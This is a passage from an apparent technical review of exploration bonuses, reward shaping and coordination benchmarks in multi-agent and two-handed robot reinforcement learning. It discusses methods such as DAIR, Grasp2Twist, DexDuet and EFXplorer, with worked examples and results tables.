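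The two findings are compatible if a single controller does better mainly because it observes more. The multi-agent learners in Bi-DexHands lacked some of that information, whereas DexDuet's policies receive the partner's state directly. The tasks and algorithms also differed, so this explanation is an inference. A shared network suits two hands of the same model particularly well, and it might help less on a robot with a gripper on one arm and a screwdriver on the other.

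### Keeping each arm on its own object

Two policies that both see the whole scene can still go for the same object, or one can do all the work. DAIR, the 2021 method described earlier, addresses both problems by penalizing overlap between the two arms' attention. Each arm's attention is a list α of weights that add up to 1, and the penalty is the squared overlap of the two lists:

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \langle \alpha_1, \alpha_2\rangle^2 .$$

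Suppose one arm puts 0.9 of its weight on a block and 0.1 on a door, and the other does the reverse. The overlap is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and its square is 0.03. If both put 0.9 on the block, the overlap is 0.82 and its square is 0.67. Training adds the squared overlap, multiplied by 0.05, to the losses of the policy and value networks. Because this term is not a reward, the arms cannot accumulate it by prolonging an episode.

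Zhang, Jian and colleagues tested DAIR in simulation on two tasks with spring-loaded parts. In the first, one arm must hold a box's sliding lid open while the other puts a block inside. In the second, one arm holds a sliding door open while the other pushes a block through. The sparse reward is 1 when the block reaches its target, and the "informative" version adds 1 for opening the lid or door. The table compares the same network without and with the penalty, averaged over three seeds.

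| Task and reward | Busier arm's share of the handling (%) | Steps with the grippers too close (%) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, sparse | 74.5 → 62.6 | 6.7 → 3.6 | 39.2 → 40.0 |
| Box, informative | 77.2 → 53.4 | 7.4 → 4.0 | 33.6 → 21.3 |
| Door, sparse | 68.8 → 66.9 | 44.1 → 18.7 | 30.3 → 23.3 |
| Door, informative | 83.7 → 76.5 | 35.3 → 23.3 | 23.0 → 22.8 |

With DAIR, the grippers came too close less often in every case, though the spread between seeds was large. The arms shared the work clearly more evenly only in the box task. A simple penalty of 1 for each collision was sometimes more effective than DAIR. In the door task with the sparse reward, the grippers were too close on 12.2 per cent of steps with the penalty alone, 18.7 per cent with DAIR alone and 4.7 per cent with both. Zhang, Jian and colleagues consider such a penalty unrealistic, because real robots would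 have to collide to learn from it.

In both tasks, the networks with attention succeeded more often with the sparse reward than with the informative one. The researchers argue that an explicit reward for opening the lid or door more easily traps learning in a poor solution. All methods still used hindsight experience replay, and the longer tasks also needed a curriculum, in which training starts easy and becomes harder.

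In those longer tasks, the arms stacked or rearranged blocks. Training began with one block and added more in stages. Networks without attention could not take a varying number of blocks, and they never succeeded when trained on three from the start. After training on three blocks, DAIR rearranged eight in 33.3 per cent of attempts, and the same network without the penalty never did. DAIR did not run on a real robot.

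### Rewarding new finger contacts

Multi-fingered hands add another exploration problem, because the fingers must find useful places to touch. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *ContactExplorer*, reward them for touching an object in new ways. Their system divides the object's surface into 32 regions and counts how often each finger has touched each region. It keeps separate counts for different object positions, so a contact that is familiar while a board lies on the table can become new once the board is in the air. At each step it computes a score:

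$$S = \frac1F\sum_{f=1}^{F}\frac{c_f}{\sqrt{n_f+1}},$$

where F is the number of fingers, c_f is 1 if finger f is touching the object and 0 otherwise, and n_f is the number of earlier contacts between that finger and that region. The learner receives a bonus only when S exceeds its highest value so far in the episode.

With four fingers, a first touch by one finger gives a score of 0.25, and two first touches at the same step give 0.5. If one finger touches and lets go before another touches, the score never exceeds 0.25 and the second touch adds no bonus. The formula therefore favours simultaneous contacts, which is useful when an object needs support from several sides. A second bonus encourages the robot to move its fingers towards rarely touched regions before they make contact.

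One policy controlled both arms and hands with 44 commands per step. In the board-lifting task, the robot had to lift a board too large for one hand. With the task reward alone, the success rate averaged 36 per cent over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 44 points, so some runs nearly always succeeded and others almost never did. With the contact bonuses, the average was 80 per cent and the standard deviation was 9 points. Three other exploration bonuses, based on state counts, errors in predicting contact forces, and the novelty of hand-object distances, gave success rates between 16 and 38 per cent.

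In the second two-handed task, opening a waffle iron or a box, the robots reached 92 per cent with the task reward alone and 96 per cent with the bonuses added. The gap was larger after 40 per cent of the training, at 74 per cent without the bonuses and 85 per cent with them.

These tests used a dense task reward. It rewarded each hand for getting closer to the object, then progress in raising the board or opening the joint, and added a bonus for success. The experiments show that a contact bonus can make learning much more reliable when such guidance isn't quite enough, but they don't show how it affects learning when only success is rewarded.

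The count-based bonus is also poorly suited to tasks that need the same contact repeatedly, because it shrinks each time. The real-robot tests used a single arm and hand to pull an object out of a tight row. The robot moved the object to its goal in 10 of 30 trials with the bonuses and 1 of 30 without them.

### Noise shaped by human hands

Gupta and colleagues change the random movements instead of the reward. They take human hand poses from a dataset of 100,000 hours of first-person video and convert them to poses of a robot hand. They then use principal component analysis to find patterns in which the joints tend to move together, such as all fingers closing. During training, the learner adds noise along these patterns to the usual independent noise, and the total noise is split equally between the two at the start.

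A simplified calculation shows why shared noise helps. Suppose a grasp needs 16 joints to bend inwards at the same step, and noise bends each one inwards or outwards with equal chance. With independent noise, all 16 bend inwards on average once in 2¹⁶ = 65,536 steps. If half of each joint's noise variance comes from a movement that all the joints share, the chance rises to one in 17. Real hands need more varied movements, so the method also keeps the independent noise.

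The patterns describe a single hand, so they link its fingers to each other but don't link the two hands. If each hand closes by chance on one step in 17, both close on the same step once in 289 steps.

The two-handed tests used DexMachina, which trains two simulated hands to move an object along a path taken from a human demonstration. Its full version also rewards the hands for imitating the human's motion and contacts, and begins with a virtual force that pulls the object along the path. The new noise made little difference to the full version in most settings. With the object-tracking reward alone, the noise raised the tracking score for a box handled by Allegro hands, which have 16 joints each, from 46 to 80 out of 100. It barely improved the results for Inspire hands, which have six independently controlled joints each.

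The tracking reward is dense even on its own, since it measures at every step how far the object is from where the human had it. On real robots, the method improved tool use and cube turning with a single hand, but no trial used two hands.

### Opening a jar

Jar opening is the clearest recent two-armed success on real hardware. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Grasp2Twist*, trained one policy to control two arms with three-fingered hands, one holding the jar and the other turning the lid. The policy sends 38 joint commands 20 times a second. The reward for turning is

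$$r_{\text{task}} = \mathbb 1_{\text{hold}}\;\mathbb 1_{\text{twist}}\;\mathbb 1[N\ge 2]\;\tilde\omega .$$

The first factor is 1 if the centre of the jar's body lies inside the shape formed by the holding hand's palm and fingertips, and 0 otherwise. The second is the same test for the lid and the twisting hand. N is the number of fingers touching the lid, and ω̃ is the lid's speed, capped at a maximum. Turning the lid therefore earns no reward unless the other hand is holding the jar.

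Like the synergy bonus, this formula rewards a joint effect, but it needs no models of what each hand would do alone. Instead, the designers decide in advance which hand holds, which hand turns, and what counts as a grasp. Other rewards guide each hand towards its grasp. In simulation, the robot failed to grasp the jar's body when these rewards covered only finger closeness and contact, because it could earn them by pressing its fingers against the surface without surrounding the jar.

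A hand can turn a lid only so far before its fingers must let go and regrip. Letting go lowers the reward immediately, and the benefit comes only once the fingers touch the lid again and resume turning. To reduce the immediate loss, the second stage of the curriculum let the twisting fingers earn the full closeness reward at distances up to 2.5 cm, rather than 0.5 cm. The policy learned to regrip in one of five training runs with the first stage alone, and in all five with the second stage added. A third stage varied friction, motor strength and sensor noise to prepare the policy for real hardware.

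The finished policy opened six kinds of household container in 53 of 60 trials. Replaying joint movements that had succeeded in simulation, without feedback, worked in 18 of 60. On a 3D-printed jar whose lid never came off, the fingers let go and regripped about 45 times in 30 seconds. In some failures, the twisting hand disturbed the jar until the holding hand lost its grip, because the hands and the jar form a closed chain. The trials tested a single trained policy. Once the threads had come free, a fixed movement lifted the lid.

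### Copying two human hands

DexDuet avoids much of the exploration problem by starting from a human demonstration of each task. Its basic reward measures how closely the object follows the path along which the human moved it, and how closely the robot follows the human's hand motion. But an object can stay on its path while the wrong hand holds it, or while the fingers slide. Zhang, Ding and colleagues therefore added two rewards that compare each robot hand with the matching human hand. One compares the direction and spread of the fingers, and the other compares where the palm and fingers touch the object. Without these two rewards, the contact score fell from 80.5 to 49.0, and six of 21 runs failed.

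The hardest part of a demonstration is often a short phase in the middle, such as a handover. Starting episodes just before that phase shortens the chain of actions the learner must get right by chance. DexDuet starts more episodes just before the phases where the policy keeps failing.

It also uses a virtual force to hold the object on its path, with a separate strength for each segment of the demonstration. The force weakens in segments where episodes succeed and strengthens where they fail, and its maximum strength falls to zero by the end of training. When the researchers replaced both the choice of starting points and the separate strengths with a single strength for the whole demonstration, the contact score fell from 80.5 to 74.2, while the tracking score barely changed (88.4 against 89.7).

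With Inspire hands, DexDuet's tracking score on seven demonstrations was 88.7, compared with 52.5 for DexMachina. Across four kinds of hand, the two systems tracked the object about equally well in 122 pairs of runs, and DexDuet kept the human's contacts better in 117 of them. But both systems learned to follow a movement more than to hold an object. When the demonstration ended and the target stood still, DexDuet kept the object within 5 cm of its final place for three seconds in 32.1 per cent of attempts, and DexMachina did so in 15.6 per cent.

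In the comparison of one controller with two, the per-hand policies averaged about 2.1 billion simulated training steps per run, and the single policy averaged about 2.4 billion. Zhang, Ding and colleagues then replayed some of the motions on two real robots, which reoriented a bottle and put a box on the floor, among other tasks. The robots repeated recorded commands without reacting to the object, so these runs show that the motions are physically possible but not that the policy can correct mistakes.

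### How much help the successes needed

The five systems differ widely in method, but most of them relied on guidance beyond a reward for success.

| System | Reward in the two-armed tests | Curriculum | Human data | Two arms on a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR | Sparse, or with rewards for subgoals | For stacking and rearranging | None | No |
| ContactExplorer | Dense, plus contact bonuses | None | None | No |
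| EigenDEXplore | Dense | Tested with and without | Demonstrations and hand poses | No |
| Grasp2Twist | Dense | Three stages | None | Yes, 53 of 60 trials |
| DexDuet | Dense | Adjusted for each segment | One demonstration per task | Replay only |

None of the four systems from 2026 learned a two-handed task from a reward for success alone. Only ContactExplorer uses a novelty bonus, and it adds that bonus to a reward that already guides the hands.

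These five papers are a small sample, and all use reinforcement learning. Abuelsamen's survey covers the wider field and shows an even stronger move towards human data. In 2023, 13 methods trained in simulation and four learned from demonstrations. In 2024, 15 trained in simulation and 18 learned from demonstrations. Demonstrations accounted for 22 of the 34 methods in 2025 and 8 of the 13 so far in 2026. The number of papers a year on two-handed coordination rose from one in 2022 to 16 in 2025.

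These counts probably understate how much the methods depend on people. They group methods by how the policy trains, so a system like DexDuet would count as simulation even though a human must perform the task first. The survey lists 12 papers whose task is to track a human reference. For the other methods trained in simulation, someone usually has to design the reward. Abuelsamen describes the newer approach as replacing the problem of reward design with that of data collection.

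The yearly counts combine sparse and dense rewards, so they cannot show how many simulated successes would still occur without reward shaping. Success rates are also hard to compare across papers, because definitions of success differ and trial counts are available for only 70 of the 113 methods.

### What a coordination benchmark measures

*BiCoord* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier two-armed benchmarks demanded little coordination. In RLBench2, both arms were active on 97 per cent of steps but stayed far apart. In RoboTwin 2.0 they worked closer together, but both were active on only 26 per cent of steps. BiCoord's 18 simulated tasks, such as cooking, exchanging pots and building a tower, average 4.3 stages each, compared with about 1.6 in the older benchmarks.

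Its main measure of coordination, the spatial-temporal integral, combines closeness and simultaneous activity. The original definition integrates over distance thresholds, which works out to

$$\mathrm{STI} = \frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L} m^L_t\, m^R_t\,\max(0,\,1-d_t).$$

L is the number of steps, m is 1 when an arm is moving or gripping something, and d is the distance between the two hands as a fraction of their starting distance. If both arms are always active and the hands stay at half their starting distance, the score is 50 per cent. BiCoord's tasks average 42 per cent, compared with 11 per cent for RLBench2 and 8 per cent for RoboTwin 2.0.

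Peng and colleagues trained four kinds of policy on demonstrations, including three large models that turn images and instructions into movements. The best succeeded in 46.4 per cent of attempts when trained on one task at a time, and in 27.2 per cent when one model had to learn all the tasks. The policies failed most often on tasks that required both arms to move precisely together. When trained on one task at a time, every policy succeeded in at least 81 per cent of attempts to exchange pots, but none managed more than 2 per cent when one arm had to pour a block from its bowl into the other arm's bowl. The policies started pouring before the bowls were aligned.

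The measure identifies arms that are active near each other, whether or not the task requires them to cooperate. Two arms sorting separate objects side by side could score highly. Two arms lifting a heavy bar by its ends would score zero if they never came closer together than they were at the start.

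## Keeping the intrinsic reward from displacing the task

Adding a bonus changes what the learning algorithm maximizes, so a team can earn more total reward while getting worse at the task. Suppose lifting the bar earns 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. Delaying the lift by one step reduces the value of that reward by 1 per cent. If tilting the bar earns a weighted bonus of more than 0.01 per step, waiting gives a higher return than lifting. With a bonus of 0.02 per step, a team that tilts the bar for 100 steps and then lifts it has a return of about 1.6, compared with 1 for lifting at once. The synergy bonus carries this risk because it doesn't fade. Agents that received only that bonus learned to act together without solving the task.

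Novelty bonuses fade, which limits the distortion unless the environment keeps producing new observations. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of an agent that became "addicted" to a screen flashing random images. Random network distillation is less vulnerable to such noise, but the paper notes that agents trained with it can become noticeably risk-seeking once they have used up the easy bonuses.

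### How one agent's exploration affects its partner

When agents share a task reward, one agent's pursuit of an intrinsic bonus can discourage a teammate from acting correctly. Suppose two robots usually lift the bar, and the critic predicts a return of 0.8 once both have gripped it. Robot 1 then leaves to inspect an unfamiliar corner. The bar stays down, the critic's prediction drops to 0, and the training signal r + γV(s′) − V(s) is −0.8 for both robots. Robot 1 also earns a weighted bonus of 1, so its total is 0.2 and it becomes more likely to leave again. Robot 2 becomes less likely to pull, even though it pulled at the right moment.

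One reason Son and colleagues give for replacing the weighted sum is that when one agent explores, its partners often treat the temporary drop in reward as a failure and fall back on safer behaviour, until coordination collapses. In several of their tasks, teams with a large intrinsic weight did lose coordination, but this evidence is indirect because Son and colleagues did not measure the partners' reaction separately.

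### Shaping rewards that cancel out

*Potential-based reward shaping* guides a learner without changing its goal, by taking back any reward it could collect by going in circles. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the task reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Suppose Φ is 0.5 when both robots grip the bar and 0 otherwise. Gripping then earns 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Letting go at the next step gives a reward of −0.5, which is −0.495 after one step of discounting, so repeatedly gripping and releasing earns nothing. With a plain bonus of 0.5 for every grip, a team that gripped and released forever would earn a discounted total of about 25, while the lift is worth 1.

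Over a whole episode, all the shaping rewards cancel except for the potential of the first state:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The agents' actions cannot change Φ(s₀), so the policy that was best without shaping is still best with it. If the episode ends after a limited number of steps, the final state must have a potential of 0. Otherwise the agents could gain by finishing in a high-potential state.

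Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended this result to multiple agents. Ng, Harada and Russell had proved it for single agents in 1999. With several learners, the usual goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Shaping lowers an agent's return by the same Φ(s₀) whatever policy it follows, so it does not change how much the agent would gain or lose by switching policies. The set of equilibria is therefore the same whether one agent, all of them or none receive shaping rewards.

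The climbing game has two equilibria, A with A for 11 and B with B for 7. Potential-based shaping preserves both but does not determine which one the team reaches. Devlin and Kudenko also prove that a Q-learner with shaping makes the same choices as an unshaped one whose initial action values are higher by Φ(s), provided both go through the same experiences. Shaping therefore changes what agents try early on, which can decide which equilibrium the team reaches.

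They demonstrated this in a small game. Agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, which pays 9, and a risky one, where the team earns 10 if both agents then pick the same action and loses 10 if they don't. Each version ran 100 times:

| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best outcome (10) in 72% of runs |
| A potential that favours the risky branch and matching | The best outcome in all runs |
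| A potential that favours the risky branch and mismatching | The safe branch |
| Plain rewards of 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for mismatching | Mismatching |

Under the misleading potential, the agents settled on an equilibrium of the original game. The plain rewards changed the game, making mismatching worth 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and matching only 10 + 10 = 20, so the agents learned to mismatch.

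### Why novelty bonuses don't fit

A count bonus rewards an agent for entering a rarely visited state but deducts nothing when the agent leaves. The bonus also depends on the agent's entire training history, whereas a potential in the original theory depends only on the state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee covers fixed shaping signals, while novelty diminishes during training.

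*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) identified a limitation of earlier proofs, which assumed that the potential stays constant. According to Forbes and colleagues, the paper's extension lets the potential depend on time as well as on the state, and still preserves the equilibria. A designer could therefore use novelty as the potential, so that agents gain reward for moving somewhere newer and lose it when they return. The lifelong term in JIM, the joint-novelty method described earlier, is similar but never negative, so the team doesn't lose reward when it returns.

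Forbes and colleagues convert existing bonuses into potential form. At every step but the last, any bonus equals a difference of potentials if the potential is minus the total bonus still to come. Only the last step needs a correction, so that the agents' choices don't affect the total bonus. One such correction subtracts everything the agents have collected. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the first of 100 steps would require a penalty of 2.7 at the end, to make up for discounting. In a 500-step episode, the same bonus would require a penalty of about 150, which a critic may have trouble learning.

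They tested their conversion in two small single-agent gridworlds, where it prevented the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up learning. The longer *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) adds further conversions. It also argues that lowering the intrinsic weight until the bad behaviour stops can make the bonus less useful and doesn't generally keep the best policy unchanged.

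### Giving the bonus to a separate explorer

The agents that will do the task don't have to receive the intrinsic reward. Böhmer, Rashid and Whiteson (2019), in *Exploration with Unreliable Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave it to a central controller that exists only during training. This controller sees the full state and chooses every agent's action in half of the episodes. The decentralized agents choose their own actions in the other half. They learn from a shared store of all the episodes, using only the task reward.

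The test was a hunt on a grid 41 cells high and 10 wide. Four agents had to surround either a prey in the valley, worth 5, or one on the mountain, worth 10. Only a capture earned a reward, and the first capture ended the episode. Half of the agents' upward moves failed, so the mountain prey was harder to reach.

Ordinary independent Q-learners that received the bonus directly learned faster but never found the best policy. Their bonus estimated novelty from features inside their own networks, which kept changing during training. To adjust for these changes, the estimate gave old visits less and less weight, so it never dropped to zero. Böhmer and colleagues subtracted a threshold to remove the remainder, but the bonus still seemed to distract the agents when their policy should have been settling.

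With the central explorer, the decentralized agents learned faster still, and their performance stayed stable once they had found the mountain prey. The explorer remained suboptimal, which lowered scores during training but not in tests, where the decentralized agents acted alone. If the explorer had controlled every episode, the decentralized agents would never have seen the consequences of their own deviations.

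The experiment covered one game with eight seeds. Böhmer and colleagues think much of the speedup came from the explorer's access to the full state, so separating the rewards may account for only part of it. The method also needs a learner that can use another policy's experience, such as Q-learning, rather than one like MAPPO that learns from its own recent episodes. ICES, which rewards individual contributions, later used a similar separation.

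### Setting the weight from team return and signal quality

A designer who keeps the weighted sum can change the weight β during training. Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, lower it as the team's return rises:

$$\beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,\sigma\big(\kappa\,(R_{\text{target}} - \bar R)\big).$$

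R̄ is a running average of the team's return, R_target is a return the designer considers reasonable for the task, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. In the corridor task, β ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, with R_target = 400 and κ = 0.01. β falls from 0.49 at an average return of 0 to 0.30 at 400 and 0.10 at 1,000.

Each agent then receives its own multiplier on β, based on how steady its bonus is. If the bonus has mean μ and standard deviation s, its quality is μ²/(μ² + s²). In the corridor task, the multiplier is 1 + 3 × (quality − 0.5), kept between 0.1 and 2. An agent with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a quality of 0.8 and a multiplier of 1.9. One with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 has a quality of 0.2 and a multiplier of 0.1.

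A bonus can be useful without being steady. Suppose an agent earns a bonus of 1 only when it helps push a heavy box, which happens on one step in 100. Its quality is 0.01, so it gets the lowest multiplier, even though the bonus marks exactly the event the team needs. The measure suits bonuses that agents receive at nearly every step, such as the one Oh and colleagues use, which is the distance in travel time from the agent's earlier positions in the episode.

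They compared their method with eight others on seven tasks, with ten seeds each. The table shows average returns for the full method and its closest variants. In the corridor task, eight agents must cross a narrow passage from both sides. In tag, six agents chase two targets. The two combat tasks resemble StarCraft, and in the last three tasks each agent controls part of a robot's body.

| Task | No bonus | Fixed β = 0.1 | Schedule only | Agent multipliers only | Both |
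|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | −1,477 | −259 | −552 | −20 | 190 |
| Tag | 3,622 | 3,542 | 3,392 | 3,823 | 4,930 |
| Combat, 8 agents | 0.542 | 0.585 | 0.582 | 0.476 | 0.591 |
| Combat, 27 agents | 0.430 | 0.449 | 0.141 | 0.448 | 0.447 |
| Ant | 1,659 | 2,509 | 2,583 | 2,577 | 2,940 |
| Ant carrying a ball | 830 | 1,540 | 1,690 | 1,342 | 1,846 |
| Cheetah | 2,720 | 2,746 | 2,762 | 2,589 | 2,870 |

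The full method had the best return, or was statistically tied with the best, on every task, but it significantly outperformed all its competitors only in tag. In the corridor, its lead over the fixed weight was not significant, but its results varied much less, with a standard deviation of 224 against 708.

The schedule had almost no effect in the combat tasks. With 27 agents, returns stayed between 0 and 0.45 and the target was 3, so the formula kept β at about 0.40. That is too high for this task, and the schedule alone scored 0.141. The agent multipliers restored the score to 0.447. Oh and colleagues credit this to reducing the weight for agents with noisy bonuses, but a fixed weight of 0.1 for every agent scored 0.449. The multipliers may therefore have helped mainly by reducing the bonus overall.

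The method also depends heavily on the choice of bonus. In the corridor, average returns ranged from −1,097 to −1,626 with visit counts, random network distillation or an entropy reward. These bonuses had nearly the same quality for every agent, so the method could not use the multipliers to distinguish between agents. The relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stable the learner remains is unresolved, according to Bahrpeyma's review.

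### Using the smaller of two signals

Son and colleagues removed the weight altogether. Their method, EFXplorer (November 2026), aims to maximize novelty on the condition that the team's task return doesn't fall below that of the previous policy. It compares two numbers at each step. The task advantage is how much better the joint action is for the task than the critic predicted. The *exploration surplus* is the novelty an agent expects to collect from that point on, minus what remains of its *exploration budget*, the amount it is supposed to collect in the episode. The learner uses the smaller of the two:

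$$B_i = \min\{A^{\text{ext}},\ S_i^{\text{int}}\}.$$

Suppose robot 1 leaves the bar for a new corner, with a task advantage of −0.3 and a surplus of 1.5. A plain sum with β = 1 gives 1.2, so robot 1 becomes more likely to leave. Taking the minimum instead gives −0.3, so the robot becomes less likely to leave. The sum has the right sign only if β is below 0.2, or below 0.06 if the surplus is 5.

| Task advantage | Exploration surplus | Plain sum, β = 1 | Minimum |
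|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The working algorithm departs from this formula when the surplus is smaller than the task advantage, replacing the surplus with the novelty advantage, which is how much more novelty the agent collects than its critic predicted. Suppose the task advantage is −0.3 again, but the agent expects a novelty of 2, its critic predicted 1.5, and 3 of its budget remains. The surplus is 2 − 3 = −1, which is below −0.3, so the update uses 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and makes an action that was bad for the task more likely. The rule therefore protects the task only while agents are meeting their budgets.

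After each batch of training episodes, the algorithm finds the episodes whose task return exceeded a running reference. It selects the one in which the agents collected the most novelty and moves the budgets part of the way towards the amounts collected there. If no episode exceeded the reference, the budgets stay the same.

Son and colleagues report that EFXplorer earned higher returns, averaged over five seeds, than several standard and exploration-based methods, including COIN. In a combat task with five agents against six opponents, EFXplorer's agents won 60 per cent of games after 20 million steps. Their normalized return was 0.80, compared with about 0.30 for plain sums with β = 0.1 and β = 1. They stayed together and drew out a few enemies at a time, whereas agents with β = 1 fought separately and died early.

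On two other tasks, a plain sum did about as well as EFXplorer. Son and colleagues trained the plain sum with five weights from 0.01 to 1 on tag and on a task where four agents turn a heavy rod. Averaged over the weights, its normalized returns were 0.99 on tag and 1.00 on the rod task, and EFXplorer's were 1.00 on both. EFXplorer learned slightly faster and its results varied less. But the plain sum was very sensitive to its weight on a task where four agents push a heavy package. EFXplorer takes about 1.7 times as long to train as MAPPO.

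### Before the first success

EFXplorer's protection depends on a task signal. Before the first success, the task advantage settles at 0, as described earlier for MAA2C. An agent with a positive surplus then gets an update of 0, because 0 is the smaller number. An agent with a negative surplus learns from novelty, but only until it can meet its budget, which cannot grow because no episode beats a reference of 0. With an initial budget of 0, only the entropy term would drive learning.

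This follows from the formulas, though a real critic's small errors would allow some novelty updates. But one of Son and colleagues' tests suggests that the initial budgets are too small to sustain exploration. In the package task, keeping the budgets fixed gave a normalized return of 0.16 after six million steps, compared with 0.76 when the budgets could change.

The other methods keep their bonus during this phase. A plain sum and the central explorer of Böhmer and colleagues both pass it on in full. Oh and colleagues' schedule also allows exploration, but it starts every agent at the lowest multiplier, which makes the initial weight 0.05 in most of their tasks, and raises the multipliers over the first few hundred updates. If the reward for success is only 1, however, the schedule barely reacts with κ = 0.01, since σ falls only from 0.5025 to 0.5 as the return rises from 0 to a target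 of 1. The designer would have to choose a much larger κ.

Neither 2026 paper tested a task that rewards only success. Most of Son and colleagues' tasks reward progress at every step. The package and rod tasks come closest to having sparse rewards. A single agent cannot move the package effectively, and a stationary rod earns 0, so the team earns little or nothing until its members push together. After that, even small movements earn a reward.

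The tasks of Oh and colleagues appear similar. Their corridor has the same layout as the one in the EFXplorer paper, which comes from the same group, and that corridor rewards each step towards the goal. The ant earns rewards for moving forward. The two papers therefore show how to keep a bonus from disrupting a team that already receives guidance, but provide little evidence about how to find the first success.

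### Places the team has to visit again

A bonus can also fade too early. *When Intrinsic Motivation Fails*, a 2025 workshop paper, considers tasks in which a team must pass several *checkpoints* in order, such as one agent standing on a switch while another goes through a door. The team earns a reward only at the last checkpoint. While the agents search for later checkpoints, they keep passing through the earlier ones, so the bonus for reaching those shrinks. With a bonus of 1/√N after N visits, an agent earns 0.01 at a switch visited 10,000 times and 1 at a cell visited for the first time.

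The paper proposes that this failure depends on the number of checkpoints and on the *geometric revisit pressure*, meaning how often the layout forces agents back through places they already know. It tests this in two-agent gridworlds. In *Maze*, the agents only have to reach a room together, which counts as one checkpoint. *Pass*, *Pass2* and *Pass3* each have two switch-and-door checkpoints and require progressively more backtracking. In *Pass3*, one agent must cross the starting area again to reach the second door.

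The experiments compared a lifelong bonus of 1/√N, an episodic bonus of 1 for an agent's first visit to a cell in each episode, and the product of the two. Agents also shared their novelty, either as a simple sum or through MACE, the method described earlier. In *Maze*, all three bonuses did about equally well. The lifelong bonus was slightly worse than the product in *Pass* and much worse in *Pass2* and *Pass3*, where the product still performed well.

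These results are consistent with the proposed explanation but don't settle it, because the product also decays. After 10,000 visits, an agent's first step on the switch in an episode earns 0.01 under both bonuses, and a new cell still earns 100 times as much. The episodic factor instead removes the reward for repeated visits within an episode. If an agent moves back and forth for 50 steps between two cells that it has visited 100 times each, it earns about 5 under the lifelong bonus and 0.2 under the product. The agents may therefore have done better because they stopped revisiting the same cells, not because the checkpoints kept their value.

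Results for the episodic bonus alone could help separate these explanations, since that bonus doesn't diminish from one episode to the next, but the paper discusses them only for *Maze*. Comparing the maps also doesn't fully separate the effect of backtracking from that of the number of checkpoints. Backtracking may matter more, since *Pass* has more checkpoints than *Maze* but caused little trouble. The paper calls its experiments preliminary and its theory unfinished. JIM provides some independent support for combining the two kinds of novelty, since it did better with both than with either alone. But it measures joint novelty, and its test did not involve switches that agents had to revisit.

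## Tests against standard algorithms

Almost every result so far comes from the paper that introduced the bonus being tested. Its designers chose the tasks, tuned their own method and often ran the competitors with published settings. The best independent check is the benchmark that Papadopoulos and colleagues presented in 2025 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems. They ran eleven algorithms, none their own, on 21 tasks. Four add a bonus to a standard algorithm.

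### The tasks and the four bonus methods

All 21 tasks are fully cooperative, with no opposing team. Seven come from Level-Based Foraging, where agents search a grid for food that is too heavy for one agent. In the three-agent tasks, all three must stand next to the same food and pick it up on the same step. If they are already in place and each chooses at random among its six actions, they all choose to pick it up on one step in 216, on average. The team earns nothing until the first pickup, and its rewards add up to 1 if it collects all the food.

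Three tasks use the Multi-Robot Warehouse, where each delivery earns a reward of 1. Three use kitchens from Overcooked, and three use Spread, in which agents cover landmarks without colliding. In the two Pressure Plate tasks, agents stand on plates to hold doors open for each other. The last three are video games that the agents see as images.

The four bonus methods compute their rewards in different ways:

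- **EMC** rewards agents when a network mispredicts their individual action values. It also keeps a memory of good past episodes.
- **MASER** picks past observations with high estimated values as subgoals and rewards agents for approaching them.
- **EOI** trains a classifier to guess which agent made an observation, and rewards an agent when the guess is right.
- **CDS** rewards agents for behaving differently from one another, while letting them share useful experience.

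All algorithms trained for the same number of steps on a given task, such as 10 million in foraging and 40 million in the warehouse. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the bonus methods with the settings that the original papers recommend for hard tasks, and ran QMIX, MAA2C and MAPPO with the defaults of a shared software library.

### Each method against its own backbone

Comparing a method with its own backbone comes closest to isolating what the bonus adds. The table counts the tasks on which each method's average score was higher than, equal to or lower than its backbone's. The counts don't account for the spread between runs, so some of the differences are noise.

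| Method | Backbone | Higher | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMC | QPLEX | 3 | 3 | 13 |
| MASER | QMIX | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| EOI | MAA2C | 3 | 1 | 17 |
| CDS | QPLEX | 8 | 4 | 9 |

EMC has no scores for two of the kitchens. For EMC, MASER and EOI alike, one of the "higher" results is higher by only 0.03 or less. In most of the ties, both algorithms scored about zero.

The next table gives some of the scores, with the backbone's first and the bonus method's second.

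| Task | EMC | MASER | EOI | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 8×8, 3 agents | 0.63 → 0.00 | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.98 → 0.00 | 0.63 → 0.00 |
| Foraging, 12×12, 2 agents | 0.98 → 0.87 | 0.89 → 0.01 | 0.81 → 0.34 | 0.98 → 0.91 |
| Foraging, 30×30, 7 agents | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.06 → 0.01 | 0.71 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Warehouse, tiny, 2 agents | 0.61 → 1.66 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 2.25 → 6.58 | 0.61 → 4.00 |
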